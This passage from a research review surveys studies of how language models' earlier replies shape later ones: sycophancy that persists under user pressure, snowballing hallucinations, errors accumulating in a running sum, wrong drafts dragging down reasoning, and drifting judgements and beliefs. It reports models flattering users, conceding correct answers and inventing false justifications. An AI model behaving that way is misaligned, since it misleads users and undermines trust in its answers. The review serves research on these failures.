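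When a question came up in several conversations on similar subjects, Llama usually behaved the same way in each. For 9% to 16% of the refusal and hallucination questions, it showed the behaviour in some conversations but not in others. For sycophancy, the figure was 16% with the overconfident user and 33% with the self-doubting one. Llama always generated the most likely token, so the different contexts must have caused nearly all of these changes.

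### Angles between internal states

Each layer of a network represents the current position in the text as a *hidden state*, a list of thousands of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space. Simhi and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the layers. They averaged the hidden states for answers that showed a behaviour and for answers that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy, and 6 to 14 for hallucination.

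Across the 18 combinations of model and collection, larger angles were associated with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78). When the behaviour changed from one reply to the next, the state turned only about 77% of the angle between the averages. The researchers interpret this shortfall as a leftover of the previous behaviour and call the whole pattern a "geometric trap".

The shuffled conversations are evidence against the trap. Llama's angle for SORRY-Bench was 67 degrees with similar questions and 69 with shuffled ones, and the other angles also changed little, yet the persistence mostly disappeared with shuffled questions. If a wide angle were enough to make a model repeat its earlier behavior, the behavior should have persisted in both cases. The angle may instead measure how distinctly the model represents refusing and complying, which would matter in a single reply too.

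The correlation could arise without a trap because the points cluster by behaviour. Refusal has both wide angles and high traces, and the high traces could be due to the similarity of the requests. The incomplete turns could also arise without a trap, because a model is most likely to switch behaviour on borderline questions, and the hidden states for those questions may lie between the two averages regardless of what came before.

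Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causality. The lay summary of *Old Habits Die Hard* on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that published it, goes further, claiming that previous responses confine the model's internal state and make it hard to change direction. Finding a mechanism would require changing an earlier answer and tracing the effects inside the network.

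### A user who keeps pressing

In the History-Echoes sycophancy conversations, the user makes a new claim each turn, phrased the same way, so the pressure doesn't build up. In most multi-turn sycophancy tests, the user argues about one question for several turns. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) uses 500 five-turn scripts and records when a model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), models became less able to stick to a correct answer as a conversation went on, which the paper attributes to the user's repeated biased messages.

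*SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns, in which each new challenge responds to the model's latest reply. This makes the argument more realistic but the cause of the model's behavior harder to identify, because a challenge can build on a concession the model has already made.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites a finding from SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, that models often kept agreeing with a user after they had yielded. But SycEval used a chain of escalating rebuttals, so the user's pressure could also explain the continued agreement. *FIGS* (2026) separately objects that SycEval counts any changed answer as sycophancy, even when the change was justified.

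Repeated pressure doesn't always increase sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in the written reasoning of models that handle images as well as text. Sycophancy fell from 37% under single-turn pressure to 11% under multi-turn pressure for Grok-4.2-Reasoning, but only from 61% to 57% for Mistral-Small-4.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) use the design that best separates the effect of user pressure from that of the assistant's earlier answer. They gave models short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asked whether the action was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves and ran each case once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable". The user then stated an opinion, asked something like "Are you sure?", or made a neutral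 remark about having looked at the question again, and the model gave a second verdict.

Replies to the neutral remark show how often a model keeps the planted verdict without pressure. At the end of the first stage of its training, OLMo-3 7B, an openly documented model, abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. Planting "wrong" instead of "acceptable" therefore raised the chance of a second "wrong" by only 8 percentage points, from 46% to 54%. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the model abandoned the verdict 70% of the time. Without the neutral remark for comparison, all of that 70% would have looked like the effect of pressure.

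Other models hold to a verdict more firmly until the user disagrees. On the peanut account, Hermes-3, an instruction-tuned model, changed its verdict with probability 0.12 after the neutral remark and 0.94 after an opposing opinion. Its own earlier answer seemed to influence it, but the user's opinion had a much stronger effect.

An earlier answer can protect against sycophancy, because a model that has given an honest verdict may tend to keep to it. Once the model has conceded, the same tendency would work against the user's interests. Huang and Cai don't test whether conceding on one question makes a model more likely to concede on the next. An experimenter could test this by planting either a concession or a polite disagreement after the same user message, then applying the same pressure to a new question.

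They also followed 30 models through training, with 741 saved versions in all. Most of the models already yielded to the user before assistant training, which then strengthened or weakened the tendency by a median of 11 percentage points. A preference for agreeable answers during assistant training therefore can't be the only source of the behaviour.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested how much a user's pressure still affects a model's answers after the user withdraws it. The user insisted on a wrong answer with growing force, then told the model to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman then compared the results with a conversation that never included the pressure. For Mistral-7B, the probability of the wrong answer was 25 percentage points higher on questions about common misconceptions and 66 points higher on harder, more technical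 ones. For the larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the increase was small on the misconceptions but 26 and 27 points on the harder questions.

Retracting the argument restored normal answers in at most 3 of the 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the whole history restored them in all 14. This is causal evidence that a retracted argument can continue to influence a model, at least for the seven instruction-tuned models tested, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer. But deletion removes both the user's false claims and the model's agreement with them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect is self-conditioning.

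### Two simulated users, two different pictures

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, studied behaviours that may encourage unhealthy attachment to chatbots, such as flattery, deference, and claims to have feelings. One experiment started with 90 opening messages and the replies from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model, which was not told about the behaviours under study, then played the user for three more exchanges. Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash in these later turns. The researchers tracked each behaviour that an opening message was known to provoke, which gave 1,125 cases.

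When the first reply showed the behaviour, 69.1%, 67.4% and 67.5% of replies in turns two, three and four also showed it. When the first reply did not show it, the rate was 25.6% in the second turn and rose to 31.5% by the fourth. Across those three turns, the behaviour appeared at least once in 82.4% of cases that began with it and 45.9% of cases that began without it.

The gap between the two groups was about 44 percentage points in the second turn and still 36 in the fourth. If each reply had depended only on the one before it, the gap would have shrunk to about 8 points by then. Lasting differences between the cases are a likely reason it did not. Regardless of what the first replies contained, a lonely user's message may keep prompting claims of affection, and one of the three models may flatter more than the others.

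Conditioning on the whole history could produce the same plateau. In the urn described earlier, a gloomy first draw raises the chance of gloom by 25 percentage points at every later draw. If each conversation instead used a single coin, picked at random from a large bag of biased coins and tossed throughout, the right mix of biases would give every sequence of gloomy and cheerful results exactly the same probability as the urn does. This would happen even though the tosses don't affect each other, whereas each draw from the urn affects the next. Larger samples of ordinary transcripts therefore could not show which process was at work.

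Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT had written the earlier replies. As they point out, this shows how a model responds to an existing conversation, but not how its own earlier replies would have changed the conversation.

Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) found much less persistence in *DyMT-ESB*, a study of social bias. They began with 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. GPT-4o-mini wrote the user's messages in response to the conversation so far and was told not to state the stereotypes openly. It also judged whether each reply endorsed or reinforced them. Across six models and up to ten turns, the share of biased replies per turn fluctuated but did not rise steadily. Long runs of biased replies were rare, and models often returned to unbiased replies. In 5% to 10% of conversations, bias reappeared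 after an unbiased turn.

Carry-over between turns can exist even when the average is flat, as the urn shows, and even when replies often return to normal. Suppose 5% of replies are biased overall, and the chance of bias is 25% after a biased reply and about 4% after any other, a roughly sixfold difference. The trace is then about 1.21, compared with 1 if there were no dependence. But an unbiased reply would still follow three quarters of biased ones, and only one in sixteen runs of biased replies would last three turns or more.

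The two studies also used different kinds of user messages. Huang and colleagues chose opening messages that had already provoked the behaviours in at least one model, which makes high rates in later turns more likely. Hida and colleagues told their simulated user to avoid provocation, and most of their conversations contained no biased replies.

Bias persisted for more turns when Hida and colleagues used a script from an older benchmark, in which the user inserts stereotyped misinformation in the early turns. For five of the six models, 84% to 98% of conversations had included a biased reply by the fifth turn. The user's false claims stayed in the context along with the model's biased replies, and either could have kept the bias going.

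## How earlier mistakes raise the rate of later ones

A short program can check a sum or a line of code, whereas deciding whether a reply flatters someone takes a judge. Researchers can therefore count a model's mistakes exactly and insert a known number of them into its history. The first studies, in 2023, reported correlations between earlier and later mistakes. Later experiments edited the history and found that earlier mistakes clearly raised the rate of later ones in models that answer immediately, but they produced conflicting results for models that reason first.

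### Early evidence from code and explanations

In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested CodeGen, a family of code-writing models, on 100,000 Python files from public GitHub repositories. They cut each file off just before the body of a function and had the model write the rest of the function. An automatic checker then looked for faults that are visible without running the program, such as an undefined name, which is a variable or function that the code uses but never defines. When the file already contained an undefined name, 26% of completions from the two-billion-parameter model added another, compared with about 3% when it didn't, which made the fault nearly eight times as likely. Across five kinds of fault, this ratio ranged from about 8 to 215.

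The ratio of 215 is for a fault in f-strings, which Python uses to insert values into text. This fault is unlikely in a file that never uses f-strings, so the ratio probably reflects each project's habits as well as any effect of earlier errors. People had also written the files, so the study measured how a model responds to someone else's code. Most faults appeared without an earlier example in the file, and only 26% of the completions with an undefined name followed a file that already contained one.

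In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what a model writes after its own wrong answer. They asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with Yes or No, before any reasoning. ChatGPT averaged 40% correct and GPT-4 averaged 17%. The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime, then explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

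When the researchers asked about these claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues called the rejected claims *snowballed hallucinations* because they theorized that the model's first word commits it to an answer and the model then writes whatever fits. Ignorance can't explain most of these claims, but comparing the two conversations gives weaker evidence that the first word caused them. Checking whether 13 divides a number is easier than explaining why the number isn't prime, so the conversations differ in more than the opening word. Prefilling "Yes" in one run and "No" in another would have tested the theory more directly.

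Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced the errors. Both then answered every senator question correctly, and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately, because an early mistake in the reasoning could also lead to later ones.

### A running sum with a rewritten history

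Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no outside knowledge and no planning. The opening message contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each later turn, the user gives one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total, and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

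Sinha and colleagues measured *turn accuracy*, which checks each total against the model's previous one. If a model answers 58 instead of 57 and then subtracts 64 to get −6, its total is wrong, but turn accuracy counts the step as correct. If the measure compared each answer with the true total instead, a single mistake would make nearly every later answer count as wrong, and mistakes would appear to cause more mistakes by definition.

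Turn accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, the researchers edited the history so that the model's earlier totals were all correct or a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With every earlier total correct, any decline since turn 1 was due to length, and any further decline when errors were added was due to those errors.

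Even with a corrected history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. This further drop is causal evidence that errors in a model's earlier turns make later errors more likely, at least when an experimenter has planted them.

The effect of length is harder to isolate than the effect of self-conditioning. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires a lookup but no real addition, while by turn 100 the total is typically in the hundreds. Some of the decline may therefore come from harder sums. Comparing different histories at turn 100 largely avoids this problem.

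Among the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the experiment, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate at turn 100 when the history was corrected. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct) were almost perfect under the same conditions, but all three became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as stronger in larger models, though part of that may be because a model that is nearly perfect on a clean history has more accuracy to lose.

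The models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

These results look much stronger than the persistence of wrong answers that Simhi and colleagues measured, which was only about 3 percentage points for Llama when the question stayed the same. But they compared replies that followed one right or one wrong answer to a general-knowledge question. In the running sum, up to 99 earlier replies could be wrong, all in the same format, and each new total builds on the last. If a model infers from its context what kind of text it is continuing, as in the diary example, then a long run of wrong totals is much stronger evidence that the writer is careless than one wrong answer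 is that the writer is ignorant. Sinha and colleagues similarly compare the effect to a drift in personality, here toward one that makes errors.

### The first mistake and the ones after it

A simple baseline shows how long a model could continue if its error rate never changed. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of H correct steps in a row is p multiplied by itself H times. Setting that equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives

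$$p^{H} = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With a per-step accuracy p of 0.99 and a target success rate s of 0.5, the task length H is 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 increases H to 693. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can let a model finish much longer tasks.

A rising error rate reduces the number of steps a model is likely to complete without a mistake. If the rate is 1% per step for the first 20 steps, 2% for the next 20 and 3% after that, the chance of a flawless run is 82% after 20 steps and 55% after 40. It drops below half at step 43, compared with step 69 if the rate had stayed at 1%.

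Self-conditioning on errors can't cause that shortening, however, because the horizon depends only on when the first mistake happens, and until then the model's history is correct. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The first mistake in each of those runs must have had another cause, such as the length of the context or the difficulty of tracking a total.

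Self-conditioning takes effect after the first mistake. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step until it makes a mistake, and a 5% chance at each step afterward. It still has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and 37% of its 100-step runs are still flawless, just as if its error rate had stayed at 1%. But the average number of mistakes per 100-step run rises from 1 to about 2.5. This increase makes little difference in a task that one error ruins, but it matters much more when a person or a program can repair occasional errors, because the errors now come in clusters.

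### When models reason before they answer

When Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step, accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. This version was hard to set up. Changing only the final totals made them contradict the reasoning in the history, and when the researchers removed that reasoning, the models stopped reasoning in later turns despite instructions to continue. This is also self-conditioning, since the models were copying the format of their earlier replies. The researchers eventually used a program to write flawed reasoning for every earlier turn, so the models were continuing from text that may have differed considerably from their own.

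With thinking enabled, however, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 regardless of the share of errors, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause may be reinforcement learning or the removal of old reasoning from the context, which could lead a model to treat each turn independently.

The researchers found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier totals. A model can still keep a running sum by adding up every number from the beginning, because the user's messages contain all the words. If the models did this, the wrong totals did no harm because the models never used them. This protection would be narrower than the ability to recover from a mistake, and might not extend to tasks where the model has to build on its earlier work. Removing older turns from the context also helped models without thinking, which fits this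 interpretation.

Thinking models can handle a great deal of their own text. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words in one message and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 with thinking reached 2,176 words, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. Even the largest models that answered without reasoning did not get past six. By the formula above, GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of 99.99% per step, unless it corrected some of its mistakes before giving the final answer.

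### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Earlier mistakes affect reasoning models when the context contains a failed attempt at the problem they are trying to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 such models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. They told the models to check each draft step by step, label it correct or incorrect, and write a correct solution. The researchers chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time.

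The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models on two of the eight tasks. AIME is an American mathematics competition. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Cheng and colleagues tested the closed models, GPT-5 and Gemini, only on competition mathematics because of the cost.

| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
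|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 82 | 83 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 90 | 92 | – | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67 | 55 | 40 | 77 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52 | 19 | 21 | 78 | 42 | 39 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78 | 62 | 51 | 80 | 57 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 31 | 31 | 78 | 43 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 20 | 11 | 76 | 33 | 23 |

The AIME figures come from only 13 problems, so GPT-5's loss of 6 points amounts to less than one problem. The Game of 24 figures come from 653 puzzles and are much more reliable. On another competition, HMMT 2024, a few models did slightly better with wrong drafts than with no draft. Correct drafts generally improved results a lot, so the losses are not simply due to having a draft in the prompt.

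To find out whether the new solutions resembled the wrong drafts, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, where each solution can be drawn as a tree with numbers at the tips and operations at the branches. The *tree edit distance* between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. For example, given the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, a wrong draft might propose (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives 24, so that solution is at a distance of one from the draft. The solution 3 × (6 + 4 − 2) also makes 24, but it is further from the draft because its tree has a different structure.

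Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were more similar to that draft than solutions they wrote from scratch, even when the researchers removed an instruction allowing models to reuse sound ideas from it. Together with the drop in accuracy, this similarity suggests that models often stayed with an approach that was not working. Similarity alone doesn't show that a model repeated an error, because a small change can repair a draft, as in the example.

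Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not always restore its accuracy. When the prompt stated this repeatedly, Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 31% to 47%, still below its 55% without a draft, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 55% to 34%. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, five of the six models tested did better than they had with no draft. That may be because the questions are multiple choice, so ruling out the draft's answer leaves fewer options.

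Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at runs in which the model itself had labelled the draft incorrect. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B solved 93% of problems in these runs, compared with 84% without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B solved only 28%, compared with 52%. A model that can find the flaw in a draft probably understands the problem better than usual, which makes GPT-OSS-20B's result more striking.

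Some of the loss came from the instruction to check the draft. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B scored 59% with no draft, 42% with a wrong draft and no instruction to check it, and 21% with both the wrong draft and the instruction. More than half of the 38-point loss depended on the instruction, perhaps because checking produces long replies full of discussion of the wrong approach. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the instruction helped Nemotron-32B, which scored 49% with it and 39% without.

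The drafts also came from three strong models per task, so a model was often reading another model's mistakes. None came from GPT-OSS-20B, which had some of the largest losses. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on its own output by repeatedly giving it its latest answer, right or wrong, as the next draft. Its accuracy gradually declined over the rounds, whereas taking a majority vote among independent answers improved accuracy.

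### Why thinking helped in one experiment and not the other

Both papers tested Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, so the models are unlikely to explain the difference. This overlap also means reinforcement learning can't give these models general protection against earlier mistakes. Removing old reasoning can't either, because Cheng and colleagues also removed the hidden reasoning from their drafts.

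The difference between the tasks seems a more likely explanation. In the running sum, a thinking model can ignore its earlier totals, which offer no approach to copy, and work from the user's messages. Cheng and colleagues' instructions make the model read the wrong draft closely, and the draft contains a worked solution to the same problem, whose approach the model can adopt. Their problems are also harder than the running sum, so a model that abandons the draft may not find another way to the answer.

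The text was also placed differently, with the wrong totals in the model's own earlier assistant turns and the drafts in the user's message. If models treat assistant turns as better evidence of how they will continue, self-conditioning should have been stronger in the running sum, but it was weaker. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a thinking model a wrong draft of a different problem, or by asking it to check its earlier totals before adding the next number.

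### Answers given too early

In ordinary conversations, a model's earlier answer is often an attempt at the task it is still working on, so it is more like a wrong draft than a running sum. Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated such conversations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The six tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving word problems.

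In one of the word problems, the user asks how long Jay will take to make his snowballs, then reveals that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before learning about the melting will probably say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because melting reduces Jay's net gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

The 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces, even though the second format gave them more than one chance to answer. Laban and Hayashi divided this loss into a drop in *aptitude*, how well a model does in its best runs, and a rise in *unreliability*, the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude fell a little but unreliability rose a lot, so the same model with the same information could succeed in one conversation and fail badly in another. We would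 expect this if chance differences in early replies had lasting effects, as the early draws from the urn did.

They attribute the problem partly to premature answers. Models wrote long replies, guessed at missing details, proposed complete solutions too soon, and relied too much on those solutions when new information arrived. But as Li and colleagues pointed out, the main comparison can't show how much of the loss comes from the model's own words. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the root cause is a gap between what the user means and what the model understands. Both could be partly right, since a misunderstanding may lead to the first wrong solution, which may then keep the misunderstanding in the context.

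Similar patterns appear in *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by taking actions and reading the results. Sinha and colleagues searched a published collection of failed runs on three agent benchmarks for cases where an agent kept repeating a mistake until the task failed. They estimate that about 20% of failures fit this pattern on GAIA, which tests general research and problem-solving, 33% on the online shopping tasks of WebShop, and 48% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. In one shopping run, the agent got stuck rewriting its search and paging through irrelevant results.

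These percentages are rough, because the researchers relied on other people's descriptions of each failure and had to judge which ones fitted. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it doesn't know how else to find a product, whether or not the earlier searches are in its context. The collection contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents recover from similar mistakes and finish the task.

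## How earlier answers and stated opinions shift later judgements

Companies use language models to review code, moderate comments and mark essays. They often put many items through one conversation, because that costs less than opening a new one for each. Many of these items have no agreed right verdict, so experimenters can't count mistakes as they can when a model keeps a running sum. Instead, they check whether the verdict on an item changes when the conversation before it changes.

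### A run of verdicts

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"), asked 12 models three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether some code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each kind had 21 test items, split equally among clearly good, borderline and clearly bad ones. The models judged every item in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges in which the verdicts were 90% yes, 90% no or evenly split. Each condition ran ten times at temperature 1, giving about 84,000 replies.

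In 15.3% of comparisons, the majority answer with a history differed from the majority answer without one. The figure was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance probably explains only a minority of these changes, since repeated answers in fresh conversations agreed about 97% of the time.

The direction of the change is harder to establish. Temkit's bias score is

$$\text{bias} = P(r \mid \text{history}) - P(r \mid \text{no history}),$$

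where r is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after a mostly-no or balanced one. A positive score after a one-sided history therefore means that the model moved toward the earlier verdicts. The table also gives Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation. The last column, calculated for this report, restates each change as a change in "yes".

| Earlier verdicts | Bias score, in percentage points | Cohen's d | Change in "yes" |
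|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | −11.3 | −0.33 | +11.3 |
| Evenly split | −10.1 | −0.33 | +10.1 |
| Mostly yes | +5.3 | +0.20 | +5.3 |

Temkit interprets these results as conformity, with negative histories having a stronger effect than positive ones. However, the formula implies that "no" became less common after a mostly-no history. Other numbers in the paper support the formula. When Llama 3.2 3B judged code without a history, it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.14. After a balanced history, its bias score was −0.45. The probability of "yes" can't fall by 0.45 from 0.14, so the score must reflect a fall in "no". For Llama and GPT-4.1 Nano, the two models whose probabilities Temkit measured directly, "yes" became more likely after both kinds of one-sided history.

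If the formula holds throughout, any history of judging made the models more lenient, and a run of rejections left them about 6 points more lenient than a run of approvals did. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of repeating earlier verdicts, and it may occur because borderline code looks better after ten bad examples.

The paper's headline effect (d = −0.17) is an average change of −5.4 points across the three conditions. That average combines scores that count "no" answers with scores that count "yes" answers, so it is a poor measure of both conformity and leniency. Counting "yes" answers in all three conditions gives an average rise of about 9 points. The effect sizes for individual models, including GPT-4.1 Nano (−0.34), GPT-5.2 (−0.17) and Claude Opus 4.6 (−0.17), have the same problem.

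The shift was larger on items where a model's answers had varied to begin with (d = −0.36) than on items where they never varied (d = −0.15). It was about the same after 5 exchanges as after 50. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, further examples kept making the models more likely to answer in character. The difference makes sense if Temkit's effect came mostly from the presence of other judgements rather than their balance, since an even split moved the models almost as far as a run of rejections.

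Temkit tested whether any earlier conversation would produce the same bias by replacing the judgements with 50 factual questions and answers, such as what the capital of France is. On code, the bias score moved closer to zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama. So earlier judgements mattered more than the length of the conversation, at least for these two models.

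The experiment can't show whether the verdicts or the items caused the shift. Temkit constructed the histories with correct verdicts, so a run of rejections was also a run of bad items. The factual questions removed both the verdicts and the items. To separate their effects, an experimenter could keep the items and reverse the verdicts, or replace each verdict with a neutral word.

Temkit also had three small models judge all 21 items of a kind in one conversation, so that each model's earlier answers stayed in view. With the good items first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. But Temkit acknowledges that the models might have given the same answers in separate conversations, because the share reached 100% as the clearly bad items began. When good and bad items alternated, the answers showed no significant trend.

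### Reading an argument and making one

A model's opinions can shift during a conversation even if the model contributes nothing to it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked the question again.

In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers and historical figures. In the research task, it searched for material itself and wrote a report. Both tasks used 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion task, one model tried for ten rounds to change another's position. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column covers attempts that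 relied on giving information.

| Model | Reading | Research | Debate | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 |

Self-conditioning can't explain the changes after reading, because the model wrote nothing during that task. It could contribute to the changes in the other three tasks. But all six models in the research task, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, changed their stated positions less often than after reading, even though they had written a report in between. They had also chosen their own sources, which may have been more balanced than the assigned texts.

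The higher figures for debate and persuasion don't show that arguing changes a model's mind more than reading does, because the questions were different and another model was arguing against it. If a model defends its initial position, its own words should help keep it there. GPT-5 did change position less often in debates than under any of the five persuasion techniques Geng and colleagues tried, but DeepSeek-V3.1 changed slightly more often in debates. The other two models showed no clear difference.

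The researchers also had models choose between actions that implied a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. After research, GPT-5's choices changed in 9.9% of cases, but its stated positions changed in only 1.7%. In the persuasion task, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while choices kept shifting as the conversation went on. A study that measures only stated opinions could miss such changes.

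### Showing, hiding and reassigning the first answer

A model's two answers to the same question can also differ by chance. If it independently picks one of two options with probability 0.8 each time, its answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Measuring the influence of the first answer therefore requires a comparison in which the model answers again without seeing its first answer.

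In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second message gave the answer of a supposed adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer blanked out. The researchers either left the model's own first answer visible or replaced it with "xx", then asked for a final answer.

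| Model and advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o, no advice | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, opposing advice | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview, all advice | 42.6% | 18.1% |
| o1-preview, opposing advice | 81.8% | 36.2% |

The columns differ only in whether the model could see its first answer, so this is causal evidence that seeing the answer makes a model more likely to repeat it. The model had produced that answer itself, which avoids the usual doubt about planted text. How much visibility protected the answer against advice varied a great deal. GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer without advice, but when the adviser disagreed, it changed a visible answer nearly as often as a hidden one.

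Kumaran and colleagues also calculated how confident an ideal Bayesian reasoner would be. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds in favour of the answer fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, so the model should keep its answer but be only 63% sure of it.

Without advice, Gemma's confidence was close to the ideal when its first answer was hidden and 21 percentage points too high when that answer was visible. Seeing the answer added no information about the city, so the extra confidence was unjustified. Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

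In a task where Gemma had to pick the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still checking the answer against the question rather than simply copying what it saw. In another test, the researchers invented cities, so that Gemma had no stored knowledge of them, and put their latitudes in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of the time, compared with 33.2% when it was not). This is evidence against the idea that text in the context simply outweighs knowledge stored in the weights.

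In the variation most relevant to self-conditioning, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The model now switched away from that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that models stick to an answer because it is their own.

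Gemma's own earlier answer about a city's latitude influenced it more than another model's answer did, although the other model's answer should count for more as evidence because it can contain new information. But Gemma was told in the prompt that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave it a reason to disregard that answer. A cleaner test would state the same accuracy for both sources and change only the name of the author.

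### GPT-4o and the essay about Putin

Psychologists have long found that people who write an essay in favour of a view they don't hold often move toward that view, especially if they believe they chose to write it. One explanation, *cognitive dissonance*, is that people change their attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against it. People who are ordered to write the essay can attribute it to the order, so they have less reason to change their minds.

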